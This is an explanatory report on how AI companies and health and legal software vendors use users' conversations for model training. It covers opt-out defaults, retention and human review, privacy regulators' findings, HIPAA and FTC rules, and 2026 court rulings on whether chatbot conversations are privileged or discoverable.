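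Blueprint's policy lets it improve its models using data derived from information processed through its services, which is broad enough to include session transcripts. The explanation may be innocent, for example if Blueprint uses only counts of which buttons therapists click. A therapist who relied on the trust page would have good reason to ask for that page's promise in the contract.

According to *Jacobin*'s *Your Therapist's Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* (2025), some makers of note-taking software for therapists included terms that allowed patients' records to be sold and used to train other AI applications. Therapists may have accepted those terms without noticing them.

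Even a reliable ban on training would leave some patients unhappy. Michigan Public's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* (2026) describes Molly Quinn, an Arkansas librarian who asked for time to research her therapist's new AI tool, then realized partway through the session that it was already recording her. She later found another therapist. Berries, one vendor in the story, says it deletes audio immediately and never trains on sessions, but neither practice would have given Quinn time to decide before she was recorded.

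### Separate rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies behind general chatbots have also set different training rules for their health products. Besides its promise about connected medical records, OpenAI has said it will not train on what clinicians enter into ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version for care organizations. Health care customers can also sign OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum*, a separate contract that includes a business associate agreement.

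Anthropic made a similar distinction in January 2026, when it let users of its chatbot Claude connect their health records and said it would not train models on that data. A user who describes her symptoms without connecting any records is protected only by her ordinary training setting, as she would be at OpenAI.

### Why law firms refuse

Lawyers have received some of the clearest promises about training. Harvey, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have all marketed their legal AI assistants with assurances that client documents will not be used to train the underlying large language models.

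Law firms have strong reasons to insist on this. A firm owes confidentiality to every client, and its clients may compete with or sue one another. Suppose a lawyer uses an AI assistant to prepare a divorce settlement, and the vendor trains on the drafts. The model might later give the other spouse's lawyer a figure that the client was privately willing to accept. This may be unlikely, but the firm would gain little from taking the risk.

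Asking clients for permission would also be a burden. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering that client's information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs, and said that standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough. A firm with thousands of clients will usually find it easier to demand a ban on training than to explain the risk to each of them. The firm also has a commercial motive, because its drafts and memos are part of what it sells and a shared model trained on them would help its rivals.

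Vendors can accept these demands more easily in law than in therapy because courts publish their opinions. Harvey, for example, worked with OpenAI to train a model on US case law. A company building a therapy chatbot has no comparable public archive, which gives it more reason to use private sessions.

A promise not to train can still leave questions open. Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care* urges vendors that train on client data to specify whether the data are identifiable and how they de-identify them. It also says the contract should state whether the results stay in one client's model or are used across the whole platform. A law firm would want the same answers. These contract terms don't help the nurse when she asks a general chatbot what she has to tell her employer, because she has no law firm negotiating for her.

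### Who can bargain

Large buyers can often negotiate terms that rule out training on their users' data. After parent advocates complained about Talkspace's handling of teenagers' data, the company amended its data collection policy with New York City, which pays for teenagers to use the service. A city spokesperson told Proof News that the arrangement now prohibits using the data for anything except providing the service. Adults who sign up for Talkspace on their own get the standard terms.

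Institutions can also write the contract themselves. The University of Houston System's *General Business Associate Agreement* allows a vendor to use the data only to perform the agreed services. It also addresses conflicting click-through terms, so that an employee who clicks "accept" does not unknowingly permit more uses. Law firms advise other health care organizations to negotiate similar limits. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment Compliance Through Contracting BAAs and Data Governance* (2026) recommends restricting reuse by contract and not using protected health information to train general-purpose models.

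Business customers do not always get such terms. Holland & Knight (2026) lists a lawsuit in which customers of Figma, a design software company, allege that it changed its terms and opted them into AI training by default. A therapist in solo practice who pays a monthly fee for note-taking software is probably in much the same position, and her patients depend on the terms she accepted.

When Talkspace built tools on OpenAI's models through Microsoft, it made sure that neither company could use its patients' data to improve their products, and it got Microsoft to waive its usual 30-day logging of the data. But Talkspace's own privacy policy told patients in the United States not to use the service if they objected to its terms.

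## Does opting out keep a conversation out of training?

Consumer chatbot users can't negotiate the terms, but most of the large companies let them opt out of training on new conversations. If the nurse had opted out before asking about her lithium, and had not rated any of the answers, her conversation would very probably have stayed out of general model training at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. However, opting out does not help her sister, and few people seem to change the setting.

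### The rules at the large companies

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies were chosen from the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which left out xAI, the maker of Grok. The Stanford team started with each company's main privacy policy, followed its links, and opened a new account with each chatbot to find whatever a new user would see. They collected 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a colleague checked each person's coding.

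All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in its chatbot that Amazon might review and keep people's interactions to improve its AI models.

A study of policies can show what a company has reserved the right to do, but not what it does. The study's text and tables also disagree in places. The text describes Google as offering no clear way to opt out, but a table lists one. The table matches the current rules. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), turning off the Keep Activity setting stops Google from training on future chats.

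The entries below for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google come mainly from the companies' own documents. The entries for Microsoft and Meta are based on what King and colleagues found in May 2025, and either company may have changed its rules since.

| Company | Training on consumer chats | How long it keeps them | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On unless the user turns it off | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes. Opting out ends review for model improvement, but not for abuse, support or legal matters |
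| Anthropic | On unless the user turns it off | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Yes, to improve models, if training is on |
| Google | On unless the user turns off Keep Activity | 18 months by default; up to three years if a reviewer has read them; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Yes, for some chats. Safety review continues with Keep Activity off |
| Microsoft (May 2025) | On unless the user opts out | A limited period for most chats | Not stated |
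| Meta (May 2025) | On, with no clear way to opt out | No fixed limit | Not stated, though contract workers have described doing it |

Business customers usually get the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on data from its Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces unless the organization chooses to share it. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying organizations have the privacy that consumers must ask for. It would not help the nurse much, because she is worried about her employer. If she typed her question into her hospital's workspace, OpenAI would leave it out of training by default, but the hospital's access rules would apply to the conversation.

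The rules for teenagers vary even more. King and colleagues found that Google trained on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in, and that Microsoft did not train on minors' chats. Anthropic barred minors but did not verify users' ages. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI stated no rule, so the researchers inferred that they probably trained on teenagers' chats as they did on adults'. OpenAI now lets a parent with a linked account manage the teenager's training setting.

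### OpenAI's health promise

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations held there. In July it extended the promise to any conversation that used connected medical records.

That promise no longer holds in full. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, the company still does not train its foundation models on the synced records themselves. But it may train them on conversations that refer to those records, and on content derived from them, if the user's ordinary training setting is on. OpenAI says this is to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant."

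Suppose the nurse connects her records and ChatGPT tells her that her last lithium level was slightly low. The lab report stays out of training, but ChatGPT's sentence repeating the result can be used. The notice contains no exception for people who connected their records while the July promise was in force. They can still switch training off, but only if they learn that they now need to do so to keep such sentences out.

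Anthropic's rules have a similar gap. According to *Is my data used for model training*, Anthropic does not train on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but may train on anything the user copies from them into the chat.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until it announced new terms in late August 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the six that required consumers' explicit agreement before training on their chats. Existing users then saw a pop-up with the training switch already on, so anyone who clicked "Accept" without noticing the switch agreed to training. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms.

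Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice. Users could refuse, keep using Claude and change their minds later. They also had a choice before the update, but the update changed the treatment of people who didn't make one. Anyone who hadn't decided by October 8 had to make a selection before they could continue using Claude.

If a user allows training, Anthropic keeps her chats for five years. If she refuses, it keeps them for 30 days, as before. The new terms cover new and resumed chats, so a user who asked about her medication in the spring and returned to the same chat in November with another question would bring the old conversation under the new terms. Business, government and education products stayed exempt.

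Anthropic argued that the data would help it detect scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless conversations, and would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It said that keeping chats longer would support model development and safety work. These reasons explain why Anthropic wanted the data, but not why the switch had to be on by default, unless Anthropic expected too few people to turn it on themselves.

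### What the switch leaves uncovered

Pressing a feedback button can undo an opt-out. If a user with training switched off rates one answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. Even with Keep Activity off, feedback on a Gemini answer can give Google the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Google's reviewers read this material, and Google may keep it for up to three years.

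With a single thumbs-down, the nurse could therefore send Google both the lithium conversation and a letter to her landlord that she had drafted that morning.

Safety checks continue after a user opts out. Anthropic keeps a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the usage policy, and keeps the safety scores for up to seven years. Wheeler notes that Anthropic may still process flagged content after an opt-out. A desperate question about how much lithium is fatal might be flagged, so opting out could give the least protection to some of the most sensitive conversations. OpenAI makes an explicit exception for Daybreak, a program that gives approved users access for more sensitive cybersecurity work. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company may train on Daybreak sessions even on a personal account with training switched off.

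Opting out also does not cover earlier conversations. OpenAI applies the choice only to new ones. Deleting an old chat helps if the company has not used it yet, but Anthropic warns that deleted data remain in training runs already under way and in finished models. Removing them from a finished model is a separate technical problem. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. Google keeps chats that reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. It disconnects these chats from the user's account, which protects her privacy from reviewers but also prevents her from deleting those copies.

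A single opt-out does not always cover everything. OpenAI has a separate control for voice conversations, and a person who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to opt out again in each browser. Google's activity settings do not control its use of chats to create anonymized data for improving its services. For a single delicate question, a temporary chat is simpler. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, though it may keep them for up to 30 days, and a chat loses this protection if the user saves it. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. Anthropic calls them incognito chats and does not train on them, even if the user's training setting is on.

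The people whom users talk about, such as the nurse's sister, have none of these controls. Google asks Gemini users to get other people's permission before recording them in a live conversation, but it makes no comparable request when a user types out a relative's medical history. The sister may have legal rights of her own, such as the right under European law to object to the use of her data, but she would have to know about the conversation to use them.

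### Is an untouched switch consent?

Four Canadian privacy regulators considered this question in an investigation of ChatGPT completed in May 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. It also contains rare evidence of how often users opt out. OpenAI told the regulators that by October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's launch, only a "negligible" number of Canadian users had done so.

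The regulators doubted that this number reflected what people wanted. Users who did not know that OpenAI trained on their chats had no reason to look for a way to stop it. Until April 2024, anyone who opted out through the account settings also lost their chat history, which the regulators called a deceptive design pattern. They added that some people using ChatGPT on a phone without an account had no opt-out setting until November 2025. That complaint is fair, but it can't explain the 2023 figure, because OpenAI began offering ChatGPT without an account only in 2024.

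The figure is also three years old, and OpenAI's controls have improved since. Still, it is consistent with the research on defaults that King and colleagues cite, which finds that most people don't change them, especially when a setting controls something they can't see. Google's current design partly resembles the one the Canadian regulators criticized, because turning off Keep Activity stops training but also stops Gemini from saving future chats to the user's activity and disables some connected apps. The regulators ruled only on OpenAI.

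OpenAI argued that users consented by choosing to type personal information after it had told them how it used chats. Its notice advised them not to share sensitive information and warned that OpenAI might review their chats and train on them. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices rejected the argument. They found that OpenAI needed express consent, because chats could contain sensitive information and users did not reasonably expect OpenAI to train on them. A notice that appeared once was not enough. People without an account saw it only after they had sent a message and received an answer. The nurse put her diagnosis, her pregnancy and her sister's illness into her first message, so the warning would have come too late for her. OpenAI has since promised to show the notice before the first message.

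The regulators accepted that training on chats served a legitimate purpose and was proportionate, because OpenAI had used only a small share of chats, separated them from accounts and filtered out some identifiers. But the filter missed opinions and personal characteristics, including those of other people users mentioned.

For newer models, the federal office accepted that OpenAI may now rely on implied consent, meaning that a user can agree without saying so. It gave weight to a better filter, OpenAI's promise to publicize its practices in Canada, and the public's growing familiarity with AI training. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators made no finding on these changes.

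The familiarity argument is uncomfortable because OpenAI began the practice without valid consent, and it became more acceptable partly by continuing until people got used to it. People who know about training may also not expect human review. And the federal office had to take much of the improvement on trust, since OpenAI had refused the investigators' request to examine its systems.

Quebec's regulator reached almost the opposite result. It decided that OpenAI had informed account holders well enough for their consent to be valid. But since September 2023, Quebec law has required technology products with privacy settings to default to the most private one, and ChatGPT had training on by default. OpenAI replied that the law applied to disclosing data to outsiders, not using it internally, and that users had actively chosen by clicking "Continue."

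The regulator answered that the law is meant to give users a choice about the setting, and that clicking "Continue" only decides whether they use ChatGPT at all. It added that the use of chats for training was not purely internal, because a trained model could in some cases disclose parts of a chat to other users. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*, the consent issue remains unresolved in Quebec. In November 2026, OpenAI's general help page still described training as on by default.

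### Legitimate interest in Europe

In Europe, companies mostly avoid the question by not relying on consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. One basis is consent, which the person has to give actively, so a setting that is on by default does not count. Another is "legitimate interests," for which the company needs a lawful aim and has to show that it needs the data for that aim and that the person's own interests do not outweigh it. The person can object, but the company doesn't have to ask first.

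King and colleagues found that every company that mentioned the GDPR in its policies cited "legitimate interests" as a legal basis. Google relies on this basis to improve its models with typed Gemini chats, but asks for consent before using people's audio to improve its services. A recording of the nurse's voice therefore gets more protection than her typed account of her illness.

Health information doesn't fit easily into this scheme because the GDPR treats it as special-category data, along with details of a person's sex life, religion and political opinions. It prohibits using such data unless an exception applies, and the exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interests. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item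 is sensitive. This is a problem for any company that trains on chats by default. Its best defense may be that it removes health details, or any link to a person, before training, but that defense depends on how well the filter works.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would help AI developers on both points. One would confirm that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, provided people have an unconditional right to object. Another would add an exception for special-category data that remain in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found, unless this took disproportionate effort. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the changes. Even if they do, the exception seems better suited to stray details in a huge collection of web pages than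 to conversations with a chatbot whose maker knows that hundreds of millions of people ask it about their health.

### Should training start on or off?

The best argument for leaving training on by default is that an opt-in system would probably make the sample more skewed, because people who go into their settings to donate their chats are probably confident with technology and have little to hide. Microsoft, quoted by King and colleagues, makes the related argument that more varied conversations help its chatbot serve regional languages and cultures. Safety work has a similar problem, since scammers are unlikely to volunteer their chats.

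The safety argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic can process flagged chats even when the user has opted out. An opt-out system also loses conversations from people who worry about privacy and know how to opt out. The companies already forgo most of their business customers' conversations without treating that as a serious problem. Anthropic built leading models for two years while training only on the chats of consumers who had agreed. In Meta's WildChat experiment, adding users' complaints hardly improved scores on general tests, which suggests that a developer could manage with fewer conversations, though it doesn't show how few.

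King and colleagues want the law to require opt-in. They argue that users can't judge what they are agreeing to, since it is practically impossible to isolate one conversation's effect on a model, and a chatbot's conversational style leads people to reveal more than a search box does. They also object to the label on OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone," which they see as an attempt to make people feel guilty about turning it off. The label is at least one-sided, because it mentions the benefit to everyone but not the risk to the user.

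A company could also ask every user to choose, with neither option preselected. Anthropic was already using a pop-up that made users choose before they could continue. If the switch had not been preset, the answers would have shown how many people were willing to contribute, and Anthropic would have had much better evidence of consent.

Companies could ask separately for permission to train on sensitive conversations and leave them out until the user agrees. This would require software that recognizes such conversations, which would make mistakes, but companies already sort chats this way for other purposes. Meta uses people's conversations with its chatbot to personalize ads, but says it leaves out those about health, politics and religion, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*. If Meta can recognize these conversations well enough to keep them out of ad personalization,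 the same software could keep them out of training unless the user agrees.

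## What do medical, therapeutic and legal confidentiality rules allow?

In the United States, duties of confidentiality mostly depend on who receives the information. A psychiatrist who hears about the nurse's lithium has legal duties that a chatbot company doesn't have when it receives the same information. Those duties still allow some AI training, and they don't always keep a conversation out of court.

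### Who HIPAA binds

HIPAA's Privacy Rule covers health plans, clearinghouses that process billing data, and care providers that send certain transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. It also covers their business associates, such as the makers of AI note-takers. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is usually none of these, even if people ask it medical questions. A therapist who takes only cash can also fall outside HIPAA, although state law and licensing rules still require her to keep what patients tell her confidential.

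Medical records generally lose HIPAA's protection when a patient sends them to an app that isn't run on her provider's behalf, so HIPAA did not prevent OpenAI from narrowing its promise about connected records in November 2026.

### What a provider and its vendor may do

A provider can use patient information for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking the patient. Operations include assessing and improving the quality of care, so a hospital could plausibly fine-tune its own triage assistant on its patients' messages. If the project's main purpose is to produce knowledge that applies beyond the hospital, it counts as research, and the hospital generally needs each patient's written authorization or a waiver from a review board.

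A vendor has less freedom than a provider. It may use patient information only as its business associate agreement permits, and the agreement generally can't permit anything that HIPAA would forbid the provider to do. One exception lets a vendor use the information for its own "proper management and administration." A vendor might argue that this includes improving its product, but that reading would remove most of the rule's limits.

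De-identification is an easier route because HIPAA protects only information that identifies a patient or could reasonably be used to do so. Once someone has de-identified a conversation by one of HIPAA's two approved methods, the patient has no say in who trains on it. But de-identifying a conversation is a use of patient information, so a vendor may do it only if its agreement with the provider allows it, as Abridge's standard contract does.

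The exemption has a sensible purpose. Medical research depends on records that nobody can trace to a patient, and using them should do patients little harm. However, the exemption only addresses exposure, and patients' records can still be used without their consent.

### The narrow rule for psychotherapy notes

HIPAA is stricter about psychotherapy notes, in which a mental health professional records or analyzes what was said in a counseling session. A provider needs the patient's written authorization for almost any use of them. One exception lets providers use the notes in their own training programs, but only those in which students and practitioners learn counseling under supervision, so it doesn't cover training a language model. The wording also seems to require authorization before anyone uses the notes to make de-identified data.

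Few conversations qualify for this protection, so a full transcript can be less protected than a few lines of a therapist's private notes. The professional must keep the notes separate from the rest of the medical record. The definition also excludes medication monitoring, test results, and summaries of diagnosis, symptoms and progress. The nurse's lithium dose would not qualify, and neither would an AI scribe's draft that goes into her chart. A Talkspace message probably doesn't qualify either, because it is part of the therapy itself and not a separate note the therapist wrote about the session.

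### Rules for companies outside HIPAA

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against most companies for unfair or deceptive practices, whether or not HIPAA covers them. In 2023 it accused the online counseling company BetterHelp of promising to keep health information private and then giving email addresses and intake questionnaire answers to Facebook, Snapchat and other advertising companies. The FTC also alleged that a HIPAA seal on BetterHelp's website misled people into thinking that an outside body had checked its practices. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. The order also requires people's express consent for some other disclosures. Because the order concerns what BetterHelp sends to others, it is a weaker precedent against a company that trains its own model on its users' conversations.

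The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which applies to many health apps outside HIPAA. Since 2024 its definition of a breach has explicitly included disclosures the user did not authorize, even if no hacker was involved. An app that sent users' health records to an outside AI developer without permission might have to notify those users. It is less clear that the rule would cover training by the app's own company.

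The FTC's strongest remedy is to make a company delete the model itself. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. A year later it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy any algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without parental consent. The closest case to training on private conversations involved Ring, which makes home security cameras. The FTC alleged in 2023 that Ring had let employees and contractors view customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring had to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

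These were settlements, so they bind only the companies that signed them. They also depended on broken promises, missing consent or similar misconduct. The FTC has a much weaker case against a company that discloses its training in a privacy policy, even if few people read the policy.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires a company to get consent before processing health data beyond what is necessary for the service the person requested. This requirement seems to cover training on the nurse's question, since the chatbot could have answered her without training on it.

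Illinois passed a law in 2025 that bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for support, but if the software records or transcribes a session, the patient must first receive written notice of its specific purpose and agree. Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent. The law doesn't expressly ban training AI on sessions, but a therapist who told patients only that the software writes notes would have trouble defending that use.

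Utah's 2025 law covers chatbots that people would reasonably expect to provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. It bars their suppliers from selling users' messages or sharing them with third parties, with a few exceptions. It does not stop a supplier from training its own model on those messages. Talkspace could comply with this part of the law and still train its model on conversations with its chatbot, Tee.

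### A lawyer's two kinds of secrecy

Lawyers have a duty of confidentiality that covers nearly everything they learn while representing a client, including what other people tell them. The duty applies all the time, and a lawyer who breaks it can face discipline. Attorney-client privilege is narrower. It stops a court from compelling disclosure of confidential communications between lawyer and client made to get or give legal advice. If a client's neighbor tells the lawyer about the client's drinking, the lawyer must keep it confidential, but the privilege generally doesn't prevent the other side from questioning the neighbor.

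The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 calls for lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into an AI tool that learns from it, mainly to protect confidentiality. Such a tool might later reveal the information to someone else, even a colleague in the same firm who is supposed to have no access to the case. The lawyer has to explain why she wants to use the tool, what information it would receive, how others might use that information against the client, and how the client would benefit. A lawyer who asks a chatbot a general question without client information doesn't need this consent. The opinion is advisory, but state bars often follow the association's guidance.

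A client who talks to a chatbot on his own is under no such duty. He can disclose his own secrets, but courts have had to decide whether doing so entitles his opponent to see them.

### Do terms that permit training destroy protection?

Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to work out his possible defenses. The FBI later seized about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled that prosecutors could read them.

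Rakoff denied attorney-client privilege because Claude is not an attorney, the exchanges were not confidential, and Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude at his lawyers' direction. On confidentiality, Rakoff cited Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to collect prompts and answers, train on them, and disclose data to third parties, including regulators. He added that even if what Heppner's lawyers had told him was privileged, Heppner gave up that privilege by typing the information into Claude.

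The training terms therefore counted against Heppner, but Rakoff wrote that the absence of an attorney was enough to defeat his privilege claim. The policy Rakoff cited dates from February 2025, when Anthropic still trained on consumers' chats only with their explicit agreement. The ruling does not address whether Heppner had agreed. Switching training off might not have changed the result, because the policy also allowed disclosure to third parties.

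Heppner also argued that the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, covered the documents. Rakoff rejected this argument because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction and the documents did not reveal the lawyers' strategy.

Other courts have been more willing to protect work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan protected the ChatGPT use of Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself. He ruled on February 10, the same day Rakoff announced his decision in court. Patti reasoned that people lose work-product protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to get it into an opponent's hands. He wrote that ChatGPT programs "are tools, not persons," but did not discuss whether OpenAI could train on Warner's prompts.

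In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado accepted that popular chatbots collect user data for training, but held that this does not end all expectation of privacy or automatically waive protection. She compared chatbots to email, which also passes through a company's servers, and added that chatbots invite people to confide in them. But Morgan also had confidential documents from the company he was suing, and the judge barred both sides from putting such documents into an AI tool unless its provider was contractually forbidden to train on them.

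The two parts of the ruling are consistent because Morgan could risk exposing his own thoughts without having to give them to his opponent, but he had no right to take that risk with someone else's documents. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that her restriction would exclude most cheap AI tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

| 2026 ruling | Who used the AI tool | Result | Did training terms matter? |
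|---|---|---|---|
| *Warner*, February | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Her AI use was protected | Not discussed |
| *Heppner*, February | A defendant acting without his lawyers' direction | No protection | Yes, as one reason against privilege |
| *Morgan*, March | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work product protection, but he had to name the tool | Not enough to waive protection; decisive for the opponent's confidential files |
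| *Tate Group*, June | A company's principal, who was not a lawyer | Most chats protected | Not a reported reason |
| *Assini*, June | A defendant without a lawyer | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed | Not enough to waive protection |
| *Fontainebleau*, October | A defendant | No blanket protection; he must justify each claim | Not a reported reason |

In *Tate Group*, the Texas Business Court extended work product protection to someone whose company had lawyers. *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company still had to identify which of its opponent's documents its principal had shared with ChatGPT. The next day, a judge of the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, blocked a subpoena for a defendant's ChatGPT records in *Assini v Hayward* (2026). According to Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro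 Se Civil Litigant Denied*, she adopted the passage in *Morgan* about training.

Crowell (2026), the law firm's running list of such rulings, includes *Fontainebleau*, a Florida case in which the court refused to presume anything from the use of AI. The defendant has to show with evidence that he prepared each document for litigation. That seems the better approach, because a person can use the same chatbot for a legal argument and a shopping list.

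Much of the conflict comes from the difference between privilege and work-product protection. Privilege depends on confidentiality, so a company's right to train on a chat or disclose it can weaken the user's claim to it. Work-product protection is usually lost only if the material is likely to reach an opponent, and training makes that only slightly more likely. *Heppner* also conflicts with the later rulings on whether a person can create work product without a lawyer's direction. All six decisions come from trial courts, so an appeals court could still rule differently.

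Judges have been stricter about other people's documents. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* describes *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, in which the court barred the parties from uploading even nonconfidential evidence to open AI tools, partly because nobody can practically retrieve data from a trained model. On December 2, a Kansas magistrate judge ruled against Alan Tillman, who had given OpenAI's Codex access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing, but the judge held that giving the program access counted as submitting the files (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Tillman also admitted that he could not vouch for what the provider kept or backed up.

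### Stored conversations as evidence

A court can't order a company to hand over a conversation that no longer exists. Training gives companies a reason to keep conversations, though rarely the only one, since users also like to return to old chats. Under Anthropic's retention periods, for example, a subpoena that arrives two years after a chat could still obtain it if the user had allowed training, but probably not if she had refused.

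A lawsuit can also override deletion. In the *New York Times* copyright case, the 2025 preservation order made OpenAI keep even chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists exemptions for Enterprise and Edu customers and for businesses whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data, but none for consumers who had switched training off. The duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI continued to store some data dating from April to September of that year.

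The *Times* and other plaintiffs also asked for conversations, first 1.4 billion and later a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). OpenAI proposed searching the sample and handing over only the chats relevant to the case, but the plaintiffs refused. OpenAI said it was removing personal details from the whole sample and would push for the plaintiffs' lawyers and consultants to view it only in a secure environment.

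On December 2, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the logs, and a district judge upheld the order in January. According to Susskind (2026) in *Discoverability of AI Data*, Wang found the logs relevant and the demand proportionate, and considered anonymization and a protective order sufficient to address privacy. In the same case, she refused to make the *Times* produce its staff's AI logs, which she found irrelevant to the central issue. Checking those logs, more than 80,000 entries, for privileged material could also have cost over $1 million. The *Times* could object on behalf of its staff, but ChatGPT users had to rely on OpenAI to object for them, and OpenAI had its own reasons to resist.

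The 20 million chats went to a limited group under court supervision, which is very different from publication. An individual user faces a greater risk when she is a party to the case. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a teenager who sued social media companies over harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about his father's comment about a settlement. A *Washington Post* review found chatbot conversations cited in only 12 public court cases over two years, but much of the evidence in lawsuits never becomes public.

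Messages to a human therapist can also be subpoenaed, as Jennifer Kamrass's case shows. AdventHealth ended her job as a nurse practitioner in 2021, when she was almost nine months pregnant. She used Talkspace, which AdventHealth provided as a benefit, to write to a therapist about her marriage, her money and her self-esteem. When she sued for pregnancy discrimination, her therapist agreed to testify for her, and AdventHealth's lawyers subpoenaed the records, including every message she had typed. A federal judge eventually ruled for AdventHealth, finding too little support for her claim.

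Talkspace told Proof News that it did not produce the transcripts, and that only Kamrass could access and disclose them at the time. Annie Gilbertson, who reported the story, told Hepburn in *What's Happening With All Your Therapy App Messages?* that Talkspace believes it can keep transcripts private even when it receives a subpoena. Even if that is right, the company's refusal would not have helped Kamrass, because the other side could ask her to log in and supply them. A text therapy service needs some record of the conversation, and there is no evidence that Talkspace kept her messages only for training. But the archive that made her messages available to an opponent also gives Talkspace a large amount of material for a chatbot.

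### The case for an AI privilege

In response to the preservation order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2025 that talking to an AI should be like talking to a doctor or lawyer. The best reason for such a privilege is that people already use chatbots for problems they would otherwise take to a professional, and some can't afford one. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, warn that the *Heppner* ruling threatens access to the legal help that AI can provide. It seems unfair that prosecutors can obtain a poorer defendant's questions to a chatbot when a wealthy defendant's notes to his lawyer are private.

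Fear of exposure could also stop people from asking. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), which created a federal privilege for confidential conversations with licensed psychotherapists. The justices thought that therapy depends on trust, and that patients would say less without a privilege, so courts would gain little evidence by denying one. The argument that people would say less is weaker for chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people confide in them without a privilege.

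The law professor Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes in *Heppner*, argues that existing privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who has duties to the client and can face discipline. A chatbot company generally has no such license or duties. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* also defends the result in *Heppner*. On this view, a person who discusses his case with Claude has done more than write private notes.

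A privilege would also keep evidence from people with good reasons to want it. In December 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026), a US federal judge ordered OpenAI to release ChatGPT records linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, with most redactions removed. The attack killed eight people. A broad privilege could make it harder for victims to find out what a chatbot told an attacker or what its maker knew.

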